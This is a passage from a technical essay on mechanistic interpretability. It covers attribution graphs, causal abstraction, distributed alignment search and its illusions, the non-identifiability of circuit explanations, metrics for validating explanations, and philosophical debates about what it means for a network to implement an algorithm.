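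Some of the failures occur because the graphs include what attention heads carry from one position to another but leave out why the heads attended there. In one multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options but left out how the model recognised that option B, 1945, was correct. The method would probably do badly on the Mary sentence for the same reason. It could show "Mary" raising the score of "Mary", but the interesting question is why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Wang and colleagues explain the attention but not the MLP blocks, which the graphs explain best.

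The graphs also show only active features by default. If a feature would have changed the answer but was suppressed by another, researchers have to suspect its role and add it to the graph themselves, for instance after comparing two prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and features for familiar people or facts switch them off. An explanation of an answer about a familiar person therefore has to mention the "unable to answer" features, even though they were inactive.

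An explanation of a kind of behaviour, by contrast, can be right on average and wrong about a given case. It also has to account for the model's mistakes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of prompts right on this task, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported for preferring the right name to the wrong one. The figures may differ because of different prompts or a stricter definition of success. A circuit chosen because it reproduces the average gap between the two names' logits may do little to explain why the model fails on a particular prompt.

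Collecting many single-prompt graphs doesn't necessarily explain the general behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. The model used different, more specific features on different prompts, although a person might label them all "say 'during'". Researchers can also compute connections between features that do not depend on the prompt, by comparing what one feature writes with what another reads. But because millions of features share one residual stream, many pairs that are never active together still have large connections. Weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together filters out most of these, but can miss cases where one feature reliably prevents another from becoming active. This approach worked well for two-digit addition, but in most other areas the connections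 were hard to understand.

The Dallas and Oakland prompts suggest a better way to generalise. Their graphs contain different features in the same arrangement, and replacing one state's features with another's usually changes the answer to the other state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues sometimes needed larger activations to change the answer when they inserted features for places that are not US states, so the arrangement seems to suit states best. In the mechanists' terms, "city, then state, then capital" is a schema with slots that different features can fill. It is also a small causal model with three variables, and testing it properly would require swaps across many cities and states.

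## Matching a network to a simpler causal model

The model "city, then state, then capital" has three variables, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku computes a vast number of activations for every prompt. To claim that the three-variable model is true of the network, researchers have to specify which activations represent the state and how changing them should affect the answer. A simple causal model is a *causal abstraction* of a more detailed one when matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Scientists have used this idea to study weather patterns and brains. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends it to suit neural networks and argues that it covers most methods in the field, including ablation, patching and circuit analysis.

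### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with four inputs, each 0 or 1, grouped into two pairs. The task is to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the two inputs match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists use a version with pictures to test whether children and animals can reason about relations.

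The simple model has three steps. $B_1$ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, $B_2$ does the same for the last two, and $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ equals $B_2$. The detailed model is a network with two hidden layers of four units each:

$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad u_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad u_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

$$v_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+u_2-u_3-u_4),\quad v_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_3+u_4-u_1-u_2),\quad v_3=u_1+u_2,\quad v_4=u_3+u_4$$

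$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1+v_2-0.99\,v_3-0.99\,v_4)$$

The network's answer is "alike" if $y$ is 0 and "not alike" if $y$ is positive. (The preprint prints the last two weights as 0.99 without the minus signs. That must be a slip, because two non-matching pairs would then give 1.98 and the wrong answer. The larger network that this one simplifies has negative weights there.)

An *alignment map* assigns activations in the network to variables of the simple model. Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ together stand for $B_1$, which is 1 if $u_1 = u_2$ and 0 otherwise. In the same way, $u_3$ and $u_4$ stand for $B_2$, and $y$ stands for $C$. The units $v_1$ to $v_4$ don't stand for any variable.

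On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs and the second matches, so the right answer is "not alike". On (0, 0, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second differs, so the answer is again "not alike". The third row of the table shows the result of running the first input with $u_3$ and $u_4$ patched in from the second input.

| Run | $u_1$ to $u_4$ | $v_1$ to $v_4$ | $y$ | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $C$ |
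|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First input, with $u_3$ and $u_4$ from the second | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The patched network outputs "alike", although the unpatched network output "not alike" on both inputs. To compare the patched network with the simple model, we need a second map, from interventions on the network to interventions on the simple model. This map turns "set $u_3$ and $u_4$ to 1 and 0" into "set $B_2$ to 0". If we run the simple model on (1, 0, 0, 0) and force $B_2$ to 0, then $B_1$ is also 0, so $C$ is 1. We get the same result whether we run the patched network and translate its final state, or translate the patch first and run the simple model with it.

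When the two routes always agree, the simple model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one. If $L$ is the detailed model, $H$ the simple one, $\tau$ the map between their states and $\omega$ the map between their interventions, the condition is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. Every state of the simple model, and every intervention allowed on it, must also correspond to at least one in the detailed model. Geiger, Harding and Icard further require the interventions to be modular. For instance, it must not matter in which order someone intervenes on two different variables.

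The example meets the condition for every swap between inputs of this kind. After any swap, $u_1+u_2$ and $u_3+u_4$ are each 0 or 1. The output is 0 when the two sums are equal and 0.01 when they differ.

The match can fail when a researcher forces the network into a state that no input produces. Suppose both pairs match, and a researcher sets $u_3$ and $u_4$ to 1. They are equal, so the map gives $B_2 = 1$, and the simple model outputs "alike". But $y$ is $2 - 1.98 = 0.02$, so the network outputs "not alike". No input makes both units 1, and Geiger, Harding and Icard restrict this kind of match to interventions that stay within what some input can produce. So when researchers claim that a network matches a simple model, they usually mean that it matches under patches from real runs, which is little evidence of what zeroing or amplifying an activation would do.

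### Grouping variables and rotating them

The match between this network and the simple model is a *constructive abstraction*, an exact transformation in which each variable of the simple model corresponds to a separate set of the network's variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any constructive abstraction consists of three operations. One ignores some variables, as the example does with $v_1$ to $v_4$. Another merges several variables into one, as with $u_1$ and $u_2$. The third merges values. In the example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become $B_1 = 0$ because it doesn't matter which member of the pair is larger.

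Trained networks rarely divide up so neatly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with two neurons that compute whether two inputs are both 1:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8, and its output is correct for all four inputs. The obvious simple model has one variable for each input. Suppose $h_1$ stands for the first input. Let the *base*, the input the network is processing, be (0, 1), and let the *source*, the input that supplies the patch, be (1, 1). Patching the first variable gives the simple model two true inputs, so it outputs "true". In the network, patching changes $h_1$ to 0.60 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.94. The sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs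 "false".

The trouble is that each neuron mixes the two inputs. If we rotate the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$ back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network correctly outputs "true".

A rotation like this is a *translation*, which redescribes a system with new variables from which we can always recover the old ones. A translation is also an exact transformation, since it changes only how we divide the system into variables. However, an intervention on one new variable can change several old ones at once.

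### Scoring a partial match

Perfect matches are rare in large networks, so researchers report *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps for which the network and the simple model give the same answer. Over $N$ pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_L(b,s) = \hat{y}_H(b,s)\right]$$

where $\hat{y}_L(b,s)$ is the patched network's answer, $\hat{y}_H(b,s)$ is the simple model's answer after the matching swap, and the bracket counts 1 if they agree.

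An incorrect map can score highly. In the two-neuron network there are sixteen combinations of base and source. Letting $h_1$ stand for the first input fails only on the combination above, so it scores 94%. But the right answer is "false" for twelve of the sixteen, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. Most swaps don't test the map. When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the score measures only how often the network agrees with the simple model without any intervention. To interpret a score, we need to know the baseline and the kind of pairs used.

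### Searching for the map

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, is Geiger, Wu and colleagues' method for finding one by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks:

1. Write down a simple model, and pick one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. Take many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, work out what the simple model would answer on the base if the chosen variable had its value from the source.
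3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two activation vectors with the same matrix $R$. Overwrite the first $k$ coordinates of the base's vector with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the network's answer with the simple model's, and adjust $R$ to bring them closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. When $R$ stops improving, measure the accuracy, preferably on new pairs.

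With $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the activations on the base and the source, step 3 replaces $h_b$ with

$$h' = R^{\top}\left(D R h_s + (I-D) R h_b\right)$$

where $D$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. This is activation patching along $k$ learned directions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the strategy "what-then-where", because researchers first guess the algorithm and then look for its place in the network. Wang and colleagues went the other way with the Mary circuit, since they found the important heads first and worked out roles for them afterwards.

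Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks to compare two pairs of objects, using random vectors as the objects. In a network with sixteen neurons per layer, DAS found a rotation of the first layer that scored 100%, with eight dimensions for each of the two variables. The best groups of whole neurons scored 60%, and the neuron-by-neuron map closest to the learned rotation scored 73%. This network therefore had intermediate variables for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", but examining whole neurons would not reveal them. The scores are somewhat inflated because they were measured on the same data used for the search and are the best of three attempts.

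DAS can also, to some extent, find a match that the network hasn't learned. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested it on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise the score of small networks above chance, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a large random network has so many directions to choose from. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of how language models process certain sentence structures, checks for this by comparing each intervention with a control trained on the same sentence pairs but with the labels flipped. If the control worked just as well, the intervention's success would be weak evidence about the model.

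### Two searches in language models

Language models have thousands of dimensions per layer, so trying every value of $k$ takes too long. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns the number of dimensions during the search. They applied it to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its activation vectors have 4,096 entries, so the rotation matrix alone has 16.8 million entries.

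The task was to say "yes" only if a price lay between two limits. Wu and colleagues wrote four simple models that always give the right answer. The first has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit. The second adds a variable for whether the price is below the upper limit. The third computes the midpoint of the two limits and checks whether the price is close enough to it. The fourth stores both limits as a single interval.

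Swaps can distinguish these models even though the models always give the same ordinary answers. Suppose the base prompt gives limits of $1.30 and $8.55 and a price of $1.00, and the source prompt gives limits of $5.00 and $9.00 and a price of $9.50. The answer to both is "no". The source's price is above its lower limit, so swapping the "above the lower limit" variable should change the base's answer to "yes". But swapping the midpoint should leave the answer at "no", because $1.00 is further from the new midpoint of $7.00 than from the original one.

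Alpaca got 85% of the ordinary questions right. Swaps for the two models with limit checks matched or slightly exceeded that accuracy, compared with about 50% for a random rotation. Swaps for the midpoint and interval models peaked at around 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. This is fairly good evidence that Alpaca checks the price against the limits. These results don't distinguish between the two successful models, but the two are compatible, since the single-variable model is the other model without its upper-limit variable.

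*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in written addition, the 1 that moves to the next column when digits add up to ten or more, but the search failed. The researchers paired four-digit problems so that swapping the carry into one column should change only that column's digit in the answer. On problems kept out of the search, the swap produced the exact expected answer 1.6% of the time in one saved version of the model and 12.5% in another. The rates were also low on the tuning problems, at 3.1% and 9.4%.

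This test is much harder to pass by luck than a choice between "yes" and "no", because the whole answer has to be right. But a low score still doesn't establish that the network has no variable for the carry. The search may have stopped at a poor rotation, the carry might be in several places at once, or no rotation may be able to isolate it. Wu and colleagues had warned that when a search finds no alignment, the search itself could easily be at fault. A low score is therefore little more than evidence against one simple causal model at the places searched.

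DAS has worked better on some other questions. For example, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses DAS to find differences between numbers and differences between units, and reports that these differences influence how models compare quantities.

### What it takes to implement a computation

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation. An early answer was that a system does so if its successive states map onto those of the computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such mappings are so easy to find that almost anything would count as carrying out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have parts whose causal relations mirror those in the computation.

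Geiger, Harding and Icard try to make that reply precise. They start from the premise that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, and they take an interventionist view of causal explanation. They then point out that one can read a program as a causal model. In a Turing machine, for instance, the variables are the tape cells, and an intervention holds a cell at a chosen symbol. If a system implements the program, its behavior should match the program's both normally and under interventions, which is the condition for an exact transformation.

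Constructive abstraction alone would be too strict a definition of implementation, because it would exclude the trained networks in which the two comparisons appeared only after a rotation. The definition therefore allows a translation of the system into new variables first, as long as the translation comes from some suitable class, such as rotations. A system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the translated system.

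Each step is open to question. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume without argument that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, and acknowledge that some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny this. The choice of class causes more trouble. They illustrate it with a second circuit for comparing pairs. One variable, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches, and the other, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Although the circuit never computes whether the second pair matches, that value is always recoverable, since it is 1 exactly when $D_1$ equals $D_2$. With this translation, the second circuit implements the three-step procedure. But interventions become awkward, because setting $B_1$ to 1 means fixing $D_1$ at 1 and also rewiring $D_2$ to compute whether the second pair matches.

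Many people would say that the second circuit uses a different method. The problem becomes extreme if translations are unrestricted, because any network then implements any algorithm under mild assumptions, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that "implement" applies this broadly and look for stricter standards elsewhere. They think people resist calling the second circuit an implementation because the three-step procedure would be a poor *explanation* of what it does. A good explanation should predict how a system handles untried inputs. For example, a child who solves the task by comparing two comparisons should be able to do it with arrows in place of faces as soon as she can tell when two arrows match.

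Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hold that a model must match an algorithm to implement it, but that a match doesn't guarantee implementation. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, since both sides agree that a match can fail to explain anything. But under the permissive definition, a reader learns very little from the claim that a network implements an algorithm until they know which translations the researchers allowed.

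Alpaca also got 15% of the price questions wrong, while all four simple models are always right, so strictly speaking it implements none of them. A more complicated model that reproduced Alpaca's mistakes would match better. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler model may still be the better explanation, for instance because it predicts more, and because we can only identify a mistake by comparing the output with what the system was supposed to compute.

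### Whether an aligned variable is a part

Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement says that a model's variables must correspond to components and its dependencies to causal relations between those components. Causal abstraction provides an exact test for the dependencies but leaves almost entirely open what counts as a component.

In the hand-built network, which is the easy case, a mechanist can accept the units $u_3$ and $u_4$ as a part. Each subtracts one input from the other, they share nothing with $u_1$ and $u_2$, and together they register whether the second pair differs. But the simple model leaves out $v_1$ to $v_4$, where the network compares the two pairs, and a mechanist would want to know how that comparison works. The model is therefore a schema for the mechanism, with one of the activities unspecified.

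Rotated directions are harder to treat as components because every set of directions at right angles to each other is as separable as the neurons are. One can change the activation along one direction in the set while leaving it the same along the others. Involving many neurons is not a problem, since mechanists already allow a component to be distributed. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count the directions in every such set as "modular features" and leave it to experiments to find out which are useful.

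Random directions pass Craver's mutual manipulability test but do badly on an interchange test, as the random rotations of Alpaca did, because swapping values along them doesn't change the answer the way swapping the value of a particular variable would. There is therefore much better reason to count an aligned direction as a part than an arbitrary one.

Even a perfect score doesn't establish what the part does. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". One variable in their simple model records whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". Using DAS, they found 256 dimensions in layer 9 that scored 100% as that variable. But they could split those dimensions almost perfectly into two pieces, one for each word's identity. The network was storing the two words there and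 presumably compared them later. Its mechanism would then have two parts that hold words and a later activity of comparing them, where the simple model has a single variable for the relation. When they ran the same check on the network that compares pairs, they found no way to split the "match" variable, so that network does seem to store the relation itself.

In the second circuit, the variable $B_2$ is only the fact that $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, so it isn't a part in any ordinary sense. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that in such cases the carrier of the content is best understood as an operation that would put the system into the right state. An interventionist can accept this because they care about control, but a mechanist should reject it because an operation that a researcher could perform on a system isn't part of that system.

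Restricting translations to rotations avoids the worst of this, but an aligned variable still depends on the researchers' choice of variable, layer and kind of map. The search returns whichever directions best fit the role they specified. Biologists' choices also affect what they see, as in the long dispute about the Golgi apparatus, which independent evidence settled. Similar evidence is possible for networks. Wu and colleagues found that their alignment still worked when they changed the inputs and the instructions, and no one has shown as much for the carry. Tracing which heads and MLP blocks write to the aligned directions and which ones read from them would provide stronger evidence, because a mechanist could then say what the part does and how it connects to the others.

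## When several explanations fit the same network

Even when a simple causal model matches a network under every swap, a different algorithm may match just as well, or the same algorithm may match several sets of neurons. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies this idea to explanations and tests it on networks small enough for a computer to try a large share of the candidate explanations.

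### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is not, check the reverse, and answer "true" if either holds.

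To find out which method the network used, the researchers ran every possible circuit on its own, without the rest of the network, and kept the 85 that got every answer right. For each circuit, they listed all the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that agreed with the activations. They found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

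A hand-built network with two hidden neurons shows how one circuit can have two readings. It answers "true" when $y$ is positive:

| $a$, $b$ | $h_1 = 3a + 2b$ | $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(4a + 5b - 4)$ | $y = h_1 - h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In one explanation, $h_1$ is above 0 when at least one input is 1, $h_2$ reaches 5 only when both are 1, and the last step combines these two facts. In the other, $h_1$ is 3 or more exactly when $a$ is 1, and $h_2$ is 1 or more exactly when $b$ is 1, so the hidden neurons only copy the inputs and the last step does the whole computation. Both explanations fit every number in the table.

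Swapping activations can distinguish the two readings. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), and a researcher patches in $h_1 = 5$ from the input (1, 1). The output becomes $5 - 1 = 4$, which still means "true". That fits the "at least one" reading, because at least one input was already 1. Under the copying reading, the swap would make both inputs 1, so the answer should be "false". The "at least one" reading passes every possible swap in this network. Many of the 45,543 readings might fail such a test, since the researchers checked them only against ordinary activations, but the 159 matches had already passed it.

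Some of these explanations may be compatible. The researchers count two explanations as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. But a network can contain two routes that can each produce the answer, and then both circuits exist. A circuit that works on its own may also include connections it doesn't need, which Wang and colleagues' minimality test would detect. The researchers considered preferring the sparsest explanation, but more than one explanation still remained. The finding that two different algorithms both got perfect scores is harder to explain away.

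The ambiguity grew with network size in further experiments on various logic tasks, which used two to five neurons per hidden layer. From the smallest networks to the largest, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers, up to about four tasks. Spare capacity may therefore cause much of the ambiguity. If so, a language model that has to fit a lot into its weights could be less ambiguous than its size suggests.

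The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. Its final layers had only three neurons each, and these layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the whole network contains any valid circuit, it contains at least 3,209. This is some evidence that the problem persists in larger networks, although language models don't have the narrow final layers that made this search possible.

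### Any network and any algorithm

These searches matched variables to whole neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also allows rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be either. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

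- The inputs are countable, which means that someone could list them one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of text, because every prompt is a finite string of tokens.
- No two inputs produce exactly the same activations in any layer, so each layer keeps a complete record of the input.
- For every layer and every possible output, there are some activations that would lead to that output, whether or not any input produces them.
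- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
- The network gets the task right.

The second assumption seems to hold quite widely, though it may look the least plausible. Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision. They also tested 1.28 million inputs on one of their small trained networks and found no two with the same activations.

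The proof builds the map as a kind of lookup table. Inputs can produce only countably many activation vectors in a given layer, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so each vector can have its own real number as a code. The map rewrites each vector as a list of codes, any one of which identifies the input. Each entry can stand for any variable of the algorithm, because the input determines the variable's value.

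If a researcher replaces one entry with the matching entry from another input, the result is a mixture that no ordinary run produces, so the map's designer is still free to choose which activations it stands for. The designer can identify both inputs from the mixture, work out what the algorithm would output after the swap, and assign the mixture to activations that lead to that output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are always enough unused ones to keep the map reversible.

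The map therefore contains the algorithm, whether or not the network does. When the base is the Mary sentence and the source is a sentence in which Mary gives the drink, the designer looks up the pair, sees that the algorithm would output "John", and picks activations that make the model prefer "John".

The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They used reversible neural networks as maps and trained them the way DAS trains a rotation. One experiment used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and the task of the Mary sentence, usually called indirect object identification. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. The Mary sentence is ABBA because its names are Mary, John, John, and then Mary as the answer. The researchers compared only the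 two names, so random guessing would be right half the time.

The maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models of every size with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes the network gets the task right. But the proof needs that assumption only for runs that a swap leaves unchanged, because in all other runs the map can determine the answer.

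The results depended on the complexity of the map. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even before the 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Training apparently arranges the relevant information so that simpler maps can recover it, which makes a simple map's success informative.

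### Simple maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. The best evidence for this comes from another experiment by Sutter and colleagues, in which they knew the right answer. Let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ be three facts about the input, each true or false. Two algorithms always agree:

$$(P \text{ and } Q) \text{ or } (Q \text{ and } R) \qquad\qquad Q \text{ and } (P \text{ or } R)$$

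The researchers trained some networks to store the intermediate results of the first algorithm in their second layer. Linear maps on that layer scored about 100% for that algorithm and about 75% for the other. In networks trained to use the second algorithm, linear maps scored about 100% for it and 65% for the first. The difference almost disappeared with the complex maps in both cases. The linear maps' scores therefore identified the right algorithm each time. But the training had put the intermediate results into fixed groups of neurons, which ordinary training need not do, so a linear map was almost certain to find them.

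Sutter and colleagues cite findings that some models store the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map is enough for a circle because it can swap the whole plane containing the circle, but other arrangements might need a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to expect linear storage. Other researchers have to trade simplicity against accuracy, and there is no agreed way to do that. Researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be and never settled it.

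Linear maps can also mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion", in which patching a direction changes the output by way of a pathway that is normally dormant. Three neurons are enough to produce the effect:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output is always $x$, and the value reaches it through $h_3$. $h_1$ also carries $x$, but no later part of the network uses it. $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is always 0. Patching either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone doesn't change the output.

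We can now patch along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, with $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 5$ as the source. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is 1 on the base and 5 on the source. The patch adds the difference of 4 in equal shares, so $h_1$ becomes 3 and $h_2$ becomes 2. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. This works for any two inputs, so the direction gets a perfect score as the place where the network stores $x$. But the patch works only because it pushes $h_2$ to a value it never has on any input.

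Wu and colleagues defended DAS in a 2024 reply. (Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the original paper and the reply.) According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on how one defines causation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* adds that they defended DAS as useful, since an explanation found with it still lets people predict and control the model's behaviour.

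In the three-neuron example, the appeal to usefulness is correct about control, because patching the combined direction can set the output to any value. So an interventionist can include the direction in a causal graph, as long as the claim is only about what such patches do. But the patch works through $h_2$, and the ordinary output doesn't require $h_2$ to be nonzero. The result therefore seems to misidentify which part of the network normally computes $y$ from $x$.

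### New inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard responded to ambiguity by proposing that a good explanation should predict how a system handles inputs nobody has tried. Sutter and colleagues ran an experiment that fits this standard well. In their main test on the Mary task, the sentences were new but could contain names from the map's training data. When they used entirely different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the model with random weights. On the trained model, complex maps still scored 100% and linear maps did reasonably well.

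This is a good reason to take the match with the trained model seriously. The map for the random model had apparently encoded facts about particular names, like a lookup table, which has no entry for a new name. The test also takes little effort, so there is little excuse for leaving it out.

However, a map can pass because it has learned to do the task itself. Sutter and colleagues also matched small untrained networks to the procedure that compares two pairs of objects. The objects were random vectors, so the test inputs were all new, yet the most complex map still scored over 80%. A map can learn a general rule for whether two vectors are equal, so it doesn't need to have seen those vectors before. A score on new inputs is therefore much easier to interpret alongside the score the same kind of map gets on an untrained network.

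Testing more inputs can't help choose between explanations for XOR, because it has only four possible inputs and every explanation that passed the search already predicts the network's output for each. Researchers could still test different interventions, such as setting several neurons at once.

### More careful claims and better scores

Joshi and colleagues ask what a given set of experiments can justify. They define an *equivalence class* as the set of hypotheses that the available tests can't distinguish. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Researchers can justifiably claim only what is true under every hypothesis in the class. In the hand-built XOR network, before any swaps, "$h_1$ and $h_2$ together determine the answer" is true on both readings, but "$h_1$ stands for $a$" is true on only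 one.

They apply this to common methods such as ablation. An ablation experiment can justify the claim that removing a circuit in a particular way changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts, but not the claim that the behaviour is located only in that circuit. In the XOR network with 85 working circuits, nobody could justify the stronger claim about any of them. This is good advice, and following it would make the claims in many papers more modest. It would also show researchers how far the ambiguity extends, but reducing the ambiguity requires new kinds of test.

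One way to find better tests is to try them on systems whose explanation is already known. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues did this in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) with ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network and a transformer compiled from a known program. They also included the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor. A chip was a good test case because in 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor and failed to work out how it was organised, even though they could observe everything in it.

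For each system, Méloux and colleagues wrote an explanation known to be right and altered versions known to be wrong, then tested whether over thirty metrics could tell them apart. For the compiled transformer, which ranks the numbers in a list, one wrong explanation gave the first number the highest rank whenever it was the smallest. Metrics that compare only ordinary outputs or statistical patterns were unreliable, and metrics based on interventions did best. But interchange-intervention accuracy missed four of six errors designed to be hard to spot. That metric checks only the final output, so an explanation can be wrong about an intermediate step and still get a perfect score.

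They propose a replacement, the *causal abstraction error*. One version, in the notation used earlier for a detailed model $L$ and a simple model $H$, is

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[D\left(\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),\; \tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ measures how much the two states differ, and the average is over randomly chosen interventions $i$. The score can include intermediate variables as well as the output, and an intervention can set several variables at once. Some interventions also add noise to parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should make no difference if those parts are irrelevant. This metric detected all six errors.

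For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish right explanations from wrong ones, but rare errors take more to find. If an explanation is wrong for 1% of interventions, a researcher needs about 300 random interventions to have a 95% chance of finding a failure.

The results are encouraging, though Méloux and colleagues chose the passing thresholds for their main comparison after seeing how the metrics behaved. The noise test can also be too strict. In the three-neuron example, it would reject the claim that the combined direction alone carries $x$, because changing $h_3$ changes the output. But it would also reject the natural explanation in terms of $h_3$, because adding noise to the dormant $h_2$ changes the output. To avoid this, researchers would have to limit the noise to values that occur on ordinary inputs, and then the test might miss other errors.

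A more basic limitation is that Méloux and colleagues supplied the right map for each system by hand. They acknowledge that the metric alone can't rule out a map made complicated enough to pass. The metric is therefore a better test of a proposed explanation and its map, but researchers still have to decide which maps to consider.

The same is true of Asiaee's confidence bounds, which deal with uncertainty from testing only a sample of interventions. His framework lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail and then reweight the results, so that the final score still describes the original population of tests. In his experiments, a method that accounts for how much the results vary cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30. But suppose a Pythia model with random weights, which can't do the task, passed all 10,000 swaps under one of Sutter and colleagues'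 complex maps. The simple formula for a fixed number of tests would still correctly put the true score above 98.6% with 95% confidence.

### Rocks, clocks and real parts

Putnam had raised a similar problem decades earlier with his objection that almost anything carries out almost any computation. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued this for finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states according to rules. A traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green is an automaton of this kind. Putnam's argument applies to a rock as follows:

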